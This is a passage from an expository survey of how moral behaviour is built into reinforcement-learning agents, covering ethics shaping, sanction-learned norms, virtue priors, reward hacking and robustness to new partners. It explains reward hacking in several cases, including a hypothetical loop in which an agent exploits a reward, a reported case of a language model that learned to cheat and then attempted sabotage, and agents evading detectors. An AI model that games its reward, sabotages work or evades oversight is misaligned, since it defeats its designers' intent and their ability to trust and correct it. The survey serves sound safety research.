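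The results partly support the objection, since the hand-set numbers strongly affected how the drone behaved. The modelled rewards also contained moral choices. In the disaster setting, Rigley and colleagues assumed that deaths, people affected and damage costs were equally important, and multiplied the three predictions. Doubling the damage costs therefore raises the estimated need for aid as much as doubling the deaths, an equivalence many people would reject. These experiments do without rules only in the weakest sense, because nothing blocked the drone from doing harm but people still wrote the content of the reward's moral term.

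### Learning from what people do

A designer might avoid writing the content by having the agent learn it from people. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin, who proposed ethics shaping in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use records of people pursuing all sorts of goals. From these they estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each state. They also convert the agent's Q-values into probabilities, and measure the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The agent's reward for an action then changes as follows:

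- It loses a multiple of D if it is more likely than people to take the action and people almost never take it.
- It gains a multiple of D if it is less likely than people to take the action and people usually take it.
- Otherwise the reward stays the same.

Suppose people at the pond share 98 per cent of the time, chase the neighbour 1 per cent of the time and empty the pond 1 per cent of the time. An agent that shares 20 per cent of the time and does each of the others 40 per cent of the time has a D of 2.63. If the multiple is 1, it loses 2.63 for a chase and gains 2.63 for sharing. Once it shares 90 per cent of the time and does each of the others 5 per cent of the time, D is only 0.08. The correction nearly disappears as the agent comes to behave like people, but the extra fish from a chase are worth as much as before. The agent may therefore settle on behaving a little worse than people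 do.

Wu and Lin tested the method with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next. In one task, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 cells to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying. When the robot enters a baby's cell, it comforts the baby if it was crying and hurts it if it was quiet. The task reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step, regardless of what happens to the babies. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more. It also comforted more than the simulated people did, because it could plan a route past several crying babies.

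In two driving tasks, shaping led a car to hit far fewer injured cats and pick up more lost elderly people. Collisions hardly changed, but the car earned slightly less task reward when it had people to rescue.

Wu and Lin generated all of the "human" data with programs that followed ethical rules. In the milk task, the simulated people moved at random, except that they avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them, each with a probability of 0.95. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a rule from behaviour that follows it, but not that records of real behaviour contain the right rules. The researchers wrote the moral content into this data, though with real data the method could meet the demand that no designer write it.

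The milk task also made good behaviour easy. The robot could choose among 48,620 shortest routes, so it could often spare a baby without losing time, whereas a fisher who shows restraint gives up fish.

### Learning from what a group punishes

People also reveal their norms by what they punish. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from one another's punishments. Agents can hit each other with a beam, and every agent receives a record of who had the chance to punish whom and whether they did. Each agent uses this record to train a neural network, the classifier, to predict whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent then receives a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment, and loses twice as much for punishing when it does not. The rest of the agent's reward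 comes from the game.

In one game, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant the bushes in any colour. A colour grows faster the more bushes it has, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries, and the other half from green. Planting takes time away from eating, so each agent does better if others do it. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes agents that eat without planting easy to spot.

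Vinitsky and colleagues ran this game 20 times. On average, the groups that learned from sanctions planted more than half the bushes in a single colour and earned more than groups of ordinary learners. They did not punish less overall, so the gain came from a change in whom they punished. A second game, about cleaning up pollution, gave similar results over ten runs, with more punishment than before.

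Some groups settled on planting blue. If agents happened to plant blue early and punish those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the group kept doing it. Planting either red or green instead would have left half the agents better off and none worse off.

Of these attempts, this one comes closest to learning norms whose content no designer wrote, since nobody told the agents which colour to plant and the reward has no term for harm or fairness. But the reward does have a term for punishing in line with the group, so the designers decided that agents should care about conformity. They also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let learning continue in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell.

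*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a group punishes harmless behaviour. Agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. They learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those that ate it, because punishment came sooner than illness. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's returns further. Köster and colleagues conclude that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general, including the ones that matter.

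The researchers chose both taboos themselves, so the experiment clearly satisfies only the weakest of the three meanings. It also shows that a norm can benefit a group even when the act it forbids harms nobody. An agent that learns norms from punishment alone cannot tell the taboo on poison from the taboo on the harmless berry.

### The gap between what people do and what they ought to do

Ethics shaping and public sanctions both use a fact about a group as a guide to what is right. That may work on a well-managed lake, but on an overfished one the agent would learn to overfish. Wu and Lin hope to filter out such biases by using data from people with many different goals, and they limit their claim to ethical choices that do not depend on the goal. But fishers overfish in pursuit of their goal, and data from people with other goals, such as joggers and shoppers, does not show how many fish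 to leave.

Norms also change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses agents trained on text that reflects a society's norms, such as children's stories. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may contain ideas about parenting that people have since dropped, and a robot that cannot discard those ideas may help them persist.

An agent trained on sanctions also acquires the wrong kind of commitment. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between social norms, which people follow on condition that others follow or approve of them, and moral norms, which people often regard as unconditional. A preference for planting red berries should be conditional, since planting red is pointless if everyone else plants blue. A norm against driving a weaker neighbour off the pond should hold even in a group that doesn't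 punish such behaviour, but an agent that learns only from its group's sanctions has no reason to respect the norm there.

Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and note that enforcing even a good norm takes effort that may not be worthwhile. They consider the possibility of bad norms an advantage for social scientists, who want to model real societies, but it is a serious drawback for a designer who wants agents to behave well.

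Hand-set penalties can be unsafe too, since their designer grew up with the same social norms and may share their faults. But others can see the judgement behind a written penalty and dispute it, while judgements learned from thousands of records are harder to find.

### When maximising a reward counts as moral behaviour

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what must be true of an agent for its behaviour to count as moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, legal, prudential and other standards have in common. They suggest that an ordinary reward gives the agent a standard of self-interest, and that we can speak of moral behaviour only if a second, separate reward function supplies a moral standard. On their account, an agent behaves morally when it follows a policy that is best according to the moral reward.

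On this account, the patient agent at γ = 0.9 that spares the fish for the sake of its own future catch is prudent, not moral. The agent at γ = 0.4 with penalties of 1.6 and 0.6 counts as moral because sharing brings no moral penalty, which is the best any policy can do. If the penalty for a chase were 0.4, it would chase, which would be rational but immoral. The criterion therefore conflicts with the demand that the reward contain no moral term, since without one we have no basis for calling the agent's restraint moral.

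The account also offers the best answer to the objection that a moral reward is really a hand-coded rule. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish a final verdict, such as "required" or "forbidden", from the considerations that contribute to it. A reward comes in degrees, so it is more like a consideration for or against an act than a rule, which gives a verdict. The agent reaches the verdict by working out the best policy. A deduction of 0.6 for a chase is a reason against chasing, which other reasons may outweigh. They point out that the comparison is imperfect, because real moral reasons differ in kind and can't always be added together, whereas a single reward merges them into one number.

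The agent's Q-values can explain why it shares, since the penalty makes chasing the worse choice. But explaining why chasing deserves a penalty requires a moral theory, which the agent's designer supplied.

Knoks and Slavkovik use their criterion to assess three earlier approaches. Abel and colleagues' approach meets the first requirement because its agent has a separate ethical reward. But in Cake or Death, that reward implies that killing three people is sometimes the morally best act, which Knoks and Slavkovik call a very odd moral theory. The criterion tests only whether an agent has a moral standard and meets it, so an agent with a bad standard can still pass.

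The second approach, by Noothigattu and colleagues, teaches Pac-Man not to eat ghosts by learning a reward from demonstrations. The learned reward gave eating ghosts a weight of −0.97, but it also weighted other events in the game. Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral, because the reward blends moral penalties with the aims of the game. That seems too strict, since an observer could judge Pac-Man by a moral standard that was not used in its training. Still, their objection points to a real difficulty. Learning from demonstrations spares the designer from writing the moral content, but it can leave nobody able to say which part of the reward is moral.

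They rate more highly recent work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives the agent a separate reward for each of several values and ranks the values. They mainly object that the ranking never changes. In their example, saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. They also object to counting the agent's own success as an ethical value. A designer who ranks it above another value trains the agent to behave immorally when the two conflict.

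### Dispositions instead of rewards

Ghasemi and Crowley think the dispute over rules and rewards leaves out the option they prefer, which is to give agents virtues, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty or fairness that last when incentives and partners change. Agents might learn these by observing others, including imperfect role models. Ghasemi and Crowley object to rules, and they also object to single rewards because one number hides the trade-offs between moral aims and gives agents an incentive to exploit it, and because different moral theories have no common scale on which to add them. The virtue approach has attracted little work so far. Vishwanath and colleagues listed only four papers under virtue ethics, compared with 13 under the values of human experts.

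One of the methods Ghasemi and Crowley recommend already exists. Affinity-based reinforcement learning starts from a "virtue prior", a set of probabilities with which a virtuous agent would take each action. The agent then maximises

J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is its expected reward, L is the mean squared difference between its own action probabilities and those of the prior, and λ sets how much that difference counts. In a role-playing game modelled on *Papers, Please*, in which players check travellers' documents, an agent chose the honest action more often as λ rose.

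At the pond, suppose the prior is always to share, and the agent chooses only between sharing, for 1 fish, and chasing, for 1.5. If it chases with probability p, its average reward is 1 + 0.5p and L is p². The agent therefore maximises 1 + 0.5p − λp² by setting p = 1/(4λ), for any λ above 0.25. It chases 25 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 5 per cent at λ = 5. However large λ is, the agent never stops chasing completely, so this way of teaching a virtue produces a tendency to share rather than reliable restraint. A penalty of 0.6 per chase would stop it, because chasing would then yield a reward of 0.9, less than the 1 from sharing.

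The affinity method forbids nothing, but whoever writes the prior decides that sharing is virtuous, just as whoever writes a penalty decides that chasing is wrong. If the agent learned the prior from role models, no designer would have to write it, but the gap between what people do and what they ought to do would again be a problem. Ghasemi and Crowley wonder whether any such method can avoid reducing ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that, if none can, the fault may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself. The affinity method does not avoid this at the pond, where J is a single number and λ sets how many fish a lapse from virtue is worth.

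## Whether agents earn the reward without the behaviour it was meant to produce

A learning agent looks for whatever scores well, which can differ from what the designer intended. For example, if the reward penalises emptying the pond and chasing the neighbour, the agent can still gain reward by stealing from the neighbour's basket. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the written reward without achieving what it was meant to bring about. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

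### When a written reward is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the reward that the designer wrote, called the proxy, with the true reward, which covers everything the designer cares about. If J(π) is the long-run value of a policy π, the two rewards are *hackable* when there are two policies π and π′ such that

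J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

An agent that moves from π to π′ raises its proxy reward but lowers its true reward. Suppose the true reward at the pond also deducts 1.2 for each stolen fish. At γ = 0.4, sharing and stealing then has a true return of (2 − 1.2)/0.6 = 1.33, less than the 1.67 from honest sharing. The proxy ranks these two policies in the opposite order, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

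Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. The owner might reward the robot only for cleaning the attic and bedroom, or only for cleaning the attic.

| The robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
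| The attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first proxy ranks the two choices equally and never ranks the worse choice in any pair higher. The second ranks the attic alone higher, although that choice is worse for the owner.

But the first proxy is safe only if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. Suppose it can also choose at random, and it cleans the attic half the time and no other room. That policy earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, earns 1 under the true reward but 0 under the proxy. Switching from the kitchen policy to the random one therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

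The main theorem extends this to any set of policies that includes some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones.

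A tabular Q-learner that has stopped exploring is in a better position, because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value and so has only finitely many policies. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues state that every true reward has a safe proxy that is neither identical to it nor empty. At the pond, for instance, a proxy could put sharing first and tie the other two policies, whichever of them is truly worse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by excluding sets where the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. Any set of two policies shows why this exclusion is needed, since a proxy that distinguishes between them must rank them either correctly or the wrong way round.

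The definition counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy the agent would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score badly on dishes but very well on the true reward. They accept that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often hacking will occur.

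*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Given a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a fishery manager would ask, which is whether training has made things worse.

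### Bonuses that an agent cannot collect by going in circles

Designers often add a bonus for progress, and an agent may earn it repeatedly without getting anywhere. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in small circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal and not penalised for moving away. In 1999 they described a form of reward shaping that prevents this.

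The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens at every later state. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so riding in circles for ever earns the same total as riding straight to the goal.

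For the same reason, the bonus cannot change which policy is best. Suppose a designer tries to value the remaining fish by giving a full pond a potential of 2 and an empty one a potential of 0. At γ = 0.4, the bonus is 0.4 × 2 − 2 = −1.2 for each step the pond stays full, and −2 for the step that empties it.

| Worth at γ = 0.4 | Fish only | Total bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.67 | −2 | −0.33 |
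| Drive the neighbour off, take two | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Take all three | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The bonus lowers every policy's return by 2, so the agent still empties the pond. Such bonuses can speed up learning by pointing an agent towards good states before it has found the reward there. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus based on states and actions that lacks this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

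A moral reward is usually meant to change which policy is best, because the best selfish policy does harm. It therefore can't have this form or the protection that comes with it. Some moral rewards are still hard to exploit. For example, an agent that loses 1.6 whenever it empties the pond can't collect moral reward by doing so repeatedly. Moral rewards for improvement are more dangerous, because an agent can make things worse and then earn the reward for fixing them.

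### A loop in the berry game

Woodgate and colleagues gave their RAWL·E agents a sanction that adds 0.4 to an agent's reward when the lowest well-being in the group rises and subtracts 0.4 when it falls, whatever the size of the change. The following loop is constructed from the published formula, and nobody has reported an agent that learned it.

In a hypothetical version of the game, an agent can grab three berries at once from the worst-off neighbour and throw them back one at a time. Each berry is worth ten days of life. The table leaves out the ordinary daily decline, and the neighbour is assumed to stay the worst-off agent throughout.

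| Step | Lowest well-being, in days | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 40 | |
| Grab three berries | 10 | −0.4 |
| Return the first | 20 | +0.4 |
| Return the second | 30 | +0.4 |
| Return the third | 40 | +0.4 |

The agent earns 0.8 per cycle, and the neighbour ends each cycle where it began. Under the paper's other version of the penalty, the agent is not penalised for the grab if it could not have raised the minimum at that moment, and it then earns 1.2 per cycle.

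The published game gives agents little chance to earn the reward without the intended behaviour. They cannot take berries from one another, and the minimum tends to fall slowly and rise quickly, because a worst-off agent loses one day a step, then gains a net nine days in the step when it receives a berry. Over ten steps the formula gives nine deductions and one bonus, a total of −3.2, so an agent that let a neighbour decline in order to rescue it would lose more reward than it gained.

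A second possible loop needs no change to the game. Agents receive 0.5 for throwing a berry to anyone, so two agents could toss one berry back and forth for an average of 0.25 each per step. They would get more from finding and eating nearby berries, but they might prefer the loop when berries are far away. Counting throws would not distinguish this from help. The rise in the lowest well-being is better evidence that the throws in the experiments did some good.

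A designer could remove the first loop by setting the sanction to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the lowest well-being, so that the sanction scales with the size of the change. The loss from the grab would then offset the gains from the returns. But in a game without a fixed end, the sanction would also stop giving a selfish agent any lasting reason to help, as the pond example showed.

Rewarding the level itself would work better, for instance by adding 0.01 times the lowest well-being after every step. The agent would then collect 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 over the four steps of the loop, compared with 1.6 for leaving the neighbour alone at 40 days. This reward can change the best policy, and it removes the incentive to loop. However, rewarding the agent for being in a good state leads to a different kind of circling, which matters in tasks that are supposed to end.

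### Shifting rewards below zero

Rigley and colleagues guarded against drones collecting rewards without reaching their destination when they designed the reward scheme. In the disaster setting, badly damaged cells had high values. Suppose two neighbouring cells each bring a reward of 30 on every visit, and the destination brings 50 once. At the discount factor they used, 0.96, flying back and forth between the two cells forever is worth 30/(1 − 0.96) = 750, far more than the 50 for arriving, so the drone would never go to the destination.

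They therefore subtracted the highest value on the grid from every cell except the destination, which left no other cell above zero. In the example, the two cells now give a reward of 0 per visit, so reaching the destination for 50 is the better choice. Rigley and colleagues did the same with the expected survival rate in the defibrillator setting.

The shift subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step, which penalises each extra step in a task that ends. In a task that never ends, it lowers every policy's total equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. A cell that used to bring 20 now brings −10, which gives the drone a reason to skip moderately damaged areas and finish sooner. This may partly explain why some hand-set rewards relieved more damage than the model did, although the experiments do not test it.

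The same precaution could do harm at a pond where a run ends once the fish are gone. Suppose the designer subtracts 3, the largest reward, from the reward at every step. Sharing then brings −2 a step, driving the neighbour off brings −1.5, and emptying the pond brings 0. At γ = 0.9, the discounted returns of these policies are −20, −15 and 0. The patient agent that used to spare the fish now empties the pond at once, because ending the run avoids further negative rewards.

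### Damage outside the measured area

An agent can also game a reward by exploiting a gap in what the designer measures, without needing a loop. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call one kind of gap a misspecification of scope, in which the reward covers only part of the relevant space or time. Their example is a city that monitors traffic speed only on highways because monitoring it everywhere is too expensive. Traffic control trained on that measure can push congestion onto local streets. In their simulation, the reward counted speed only near the point where cars merged. The agent's true performance, measured by everyone's commuting time and acceleration, fell as its neural network grew.

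Shared resources offer many ways to earn a reward without the behaviour it was meant to produce. If a penalty applies to only one pond, an agent can spare that pond and strip the next. Agents rewarded for limiting demand on a local power plant might score well because buildings have switched to a dirtier national grid. Agents can also exploit timing, as when they satisfy the sustainability measure by waiting until the last step to strip the resource.

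In all these cases the measured quantity does improve, so checking it more carefully would not reveal the problem. Detecting the problem requires checking what the measure leaves out, such as the state of the other pond.

### Equal shares and bad turn-taking

Fairness scores compare shares and can ignore the total, as the equality reward did when both players defected. Most fairness scores also ignore timing. If two farmers take turns with an irrigation channel and each keeps it for thirty days, their totals are equal, but each farmer's crops go thirty days without water. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary fairness score would detect bad turn-taking among Q-learners.

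They used a game in which between two and ten agents race for a jar of honey in each round. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If some but not all agents arrive together, each of them gets 100 divided by the number of agents in the game, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The best arrangement is for the agents to take turns winning alone, so that with n agents each wins once every n rounds. The agents were independent tabular Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.999, and they trained for 1,000 rounds with two agents and up to 385,281 with ten.

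The fairness score is the average total reward divided by the highest total, so it is 1 when all agents earn the same. Efficiency is the group's reward as a share of what it would get if an agent won alone in every round. The turn-taking score averages two comparisons with a perfect rotation, one of how long each agent waits between solo wins and one of how many it gets. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the learners with agents that moved at random.

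| Agents | Fairness: learners | Fairness: random | Efficiency: learners | Efficiency: random | Turn-taking: learners | Turn-taking: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The learners scored well on fairness but were much worse at taking turns than random agents. With eight agents, the learners' shares were more equal than those of random agents, but their total was about a quarter lower. With two agents, one learner took nearly everything, and the fairness score reflected that.

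Papadopoulos and colleagues also built artificial sequences of winners to see what would produce such low scores. The five-agent result matched sequences in which three or four of the five agents stopped winning alone for at least 90 per cent of the run. The agents probably kept similar totals because they often arrived together, and tied agents receive equal rewards.

The agents in the table could see one another's positions but not who had won the previous round, so they lacked the information needed for a rotation. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a record of the last winner, the turn-taking score of ten agents rose from 0.01 to 0.16, still below the 0.19 that random agents scored. The score of three agents hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that stronger learning methods might do better.

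No agent hacked a fairness reward, because their only reward was honey. A fairness reward would have taught them little, since the fairness score was already close to its maximum. Only the fairness score concealed the agents' failure, although Papadopoulos and colleagues say this of traditional measures more broadly. Efficiency was below the random level in every row of the table. A researcher who looked at both measures would have known that something was wrong, but not that the agents were failing to take turns.

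### More capable agents

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested whether better learners would avoid reward hacking, as they would if it came from poor learning. They trained agents of different abilities on nine deliberately flawed rewards in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. In the main experiments, they increased the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

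In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored higher on the written reward and lower on the true one. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and their true reward fell. The written and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so correlation was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

One of the traffic experiments is also a case of exclusion. Cars on a ramp had to join a highway, and the agent controlled some of the cars. The designers wanted to shorten the average journey time, but they rewarded the agent for average speed. Suppose nine cars on the highway travel at 20 metres a second and would slow to 17 to let a tenth join at the same speed. The average speed would then be 17, but it would be 9 × 20/10 = 18 if the tenth car stopped on the ramp. Agents with small networks let the cars merge. Agents with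 larger networks learned to score higher by stopping their own cars on the ramp, which sped up most of the traffic but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

In four cases, the true reward did not fall as agents became more capable. In the Atari game, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible survived longer with larger networks, and also earned more points in the game itself. But a few agents exploited a fault in the simulator that kept their plane safe at the start of the level.

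Some of the declines also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the cost for a patient with little money. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment. In the traffic task, probably only the drivers already on the highway would defend the result.

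These agents were small by current standards, but much larger models also exploit flawed rewards. Pan and colleagues cited a text summariser that people rated worse after too much training on a learned reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the behaviour in the many known examples of reward hacking as typically unintended but benign. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported a more worrying case in November 2025. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training process. The model learned to cheat, then also misbehaved in other situations, including by attempting sabotage.

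That experiment has only limited relevance to agents at a pond. In a Q-table, learning to steal from a basket changes only the entries for stealing and for the situations that lead to it, so the habit can't spread to unrelated situations. It could in principle spread through a DQN's shared weights, but the finding concerns a language model, which has a vast range of other behaviour that could change.

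### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to use several measures. The honey game supports this, since the efficiency measure showed a failure that the fairness measure did not. But the choice of measures matters. At the pond, the lowest share would expose theft from the basket only if the researcher counts the fish each fisher keeps, because both would still catch 1 per step.

Once a measure is part of the reward, it can no longer serve as an independent check on what agents have learned. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an agent trained to maximise their turn-taking score would do well on it because of that training, so researchers would need to judge the agent by something else, such as a related score left out of training or the actual sequence of winners. In the allotments of the berry experiments, for example, the RAWL·E sanction clearly raised the lowest well-being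 of any agent, which it rewards, but not the fewest berries eaten by any agent, which it does not reward.

Automatic audits have a weaker record. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent that people had checked. They tested three main detectors on five tasks and measured how often each one rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best result was 89 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The researchers add that agents may learn to evade a detector that is used in training.

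Designers can also revise the reward after they see what goes wrong. This worked for the drone in the game reserve, where retuned reward values gave the best result of any hand-set reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its assumptions, a reward revised using feedback is no longer hackable in the less strict sense. The value of this guarantee depends on the reference policy. If that policy is how people already fish an overfished lake, an agent that does no worse may still ruin the lake.

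Skalse and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion from their theorem. They argue that designers must limit either the policies available to the agent or how hard it optimises, or else stop relying on reward maximisation. A shield limits the policies by removing actions, and stopping training early limits the optimisation. Early stopping could have helped in the Atari game, where Pan and colleagues trained an agent on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, and true performance rose before it fell. But to stop at the right moment, the designer has to measure true performance, and anyone who can do that easily could have put it in the reward.

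Skalse and colleagues also recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a safe setting, then testing that policy before using it. For a fishery, the safe setting is a simulation, which can contain errors of its own. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result for simulations that resembles the theorem on rewards. On large sets of policies, a simulation that differs from the real world in any way that affects the ranking of policies will almost inevitably rank some pair in the wrong order, even if the reward is perfect. Suppose the simulated pond replaces two fish a step but the real one replaces only one. At γ = 0.9, sharing is worth 10 in the simulation. In the real pond, the two fishers take two of the three fish, one grows back, and they take the last two in the next step. The agent ends up with 1.9, less than the 3 it would have had from emptying the pond at once,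 and the pond ends up empty in both cases.

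## Whether the behaviour survives new partners and larger settings

A reward without loopholes can still fail when an agent meets partners its designer did not expect. With a discount factor of γ = 0.4, penalties of 1.6 for emptying the pond and 0.6 for each chase make the agent share, but the designer chose those penalties for a neighbour who takes one fish per step.

### A neighbour that takes everything

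Suppose a new neighbour always tries to take all three fish. If the agent tries to share, it catches nothing and the pond stays empty for good. If the agent also tries to take all three, the two split the catch, but the pond still stays empty. The agent can save the pond only by driving the neighbour off at every step.

| Worth at γ = 0.4 beside the new neighbour | No moral penalties | 1.6 for emptying, 0.6 for a chase | 1.6 for emptying, 2 for a chase |
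|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive the neighbour off, take two | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.83 |
| Take all three | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With a penalty of 0.6 a step, defending the pond is worth 1.5, so the agent defends it. If the penalty is raised to 2, the agent does best by letting the neighbour strip the pond. A cautious designer who did not know the agent's discount factor could easily have chosen the higher penalty.

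Any chase penalty between 0.5 and 1.5 happens to produce the right behaviour beside both neighbours. But the penalty does not distinguish defence from abuse, because the agent loses the same amount whether it chases a thief or a victim. The designer could instead penalise a chase only if the neighbour took no more than one fish in the previous step. That would work if the agent had already watched this neighbour at another pond, but here it can identify a thief only after the neighbour's first grab, when there is nothing left to defend.

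An agent trained beside the old neighbour with the 0.6 penalty has its highest Q-value for sharing, so it shares when it first meets the new neighbour. The pond is gone before an update can correct the table. The reward would still favour the right behaviour, but the agent has learned the wrong behaviour for this partner. Experiments in which agents learn from scratch among new partners test only the reward, so researchers have to train agents in one group and then move them to another to test the learned behaviour.

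### Moral learners in mixed populations

In two-player games, a selfish learner could exploit agents whose moral rewards taught them to cooperate. Such agents might fare better if they could choose their partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi found in 2020 that partner choice could lead even a population of selfish learners to cooperate, because every agent prefers a cooperative partner and so agents benefit from cooperating.

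In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested partner choice among agents with different moral rewards. They used a selfish agent and four of the moral agents from their earlier study: utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness. They also reversed each moral reward to create four antisocial types. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff, and the aggressive agent receives a reward of 5 whenever it defects.

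Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move, chose a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received a reward of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator received 0. Every agent had two DQNs, one for choosing partners and one for choosing moves. Tennant and colleagues ran each of the nine populations 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

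Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, about 70 per cent of the time by the end. They also had some of the highest payoffs for the worse-off player in each pair, at around 1.5, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 in most other populations. However, ten of the 16 agents in each of these populations had a utilitarian, kindness or deontological reward. The cooperation rate was only a little above these agents' share of the population, which suggests that they did not lead many of the others to cooperate.

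The selfish agents mostly defected. Among utilitarians, the lone selfish agent cooperated for a while, but its cooperation rate fell to 10 per cent in the second half of training. The selfish agent cooperated most in the population with an equality majority, at a rate close to 40 per cent. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. Their cooperation cannot fully explain the result, because defecting in this game scores one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does. The selfish agent may also have cooperated to attract partners.

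The selfish and antisocial agents generally earned higher game payoffs than the prosocial agents, and deontological agents earned the lowest. Deontological agents learned to cooperate almost every time, yet in populations where they were the majority, only about 60 per cent of all moves were cooperative. This was because they preferred anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents as partners, and these agents then defected on them.

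This follows from the reward, because an agent that picks a known defector cannot incur the deduction of 5 for defecting on a cooperator. The deduction probably still mattered to agents that had learned to cooperate, because they chose a random move 5 per cent of the time and so defected on about 2.5 per cent of their moves. These random defections lower an agent's reward by an average of 0.125 a game when its partner cooperates, but not when its partner defects. Being exploited does not lower its moral reward either.

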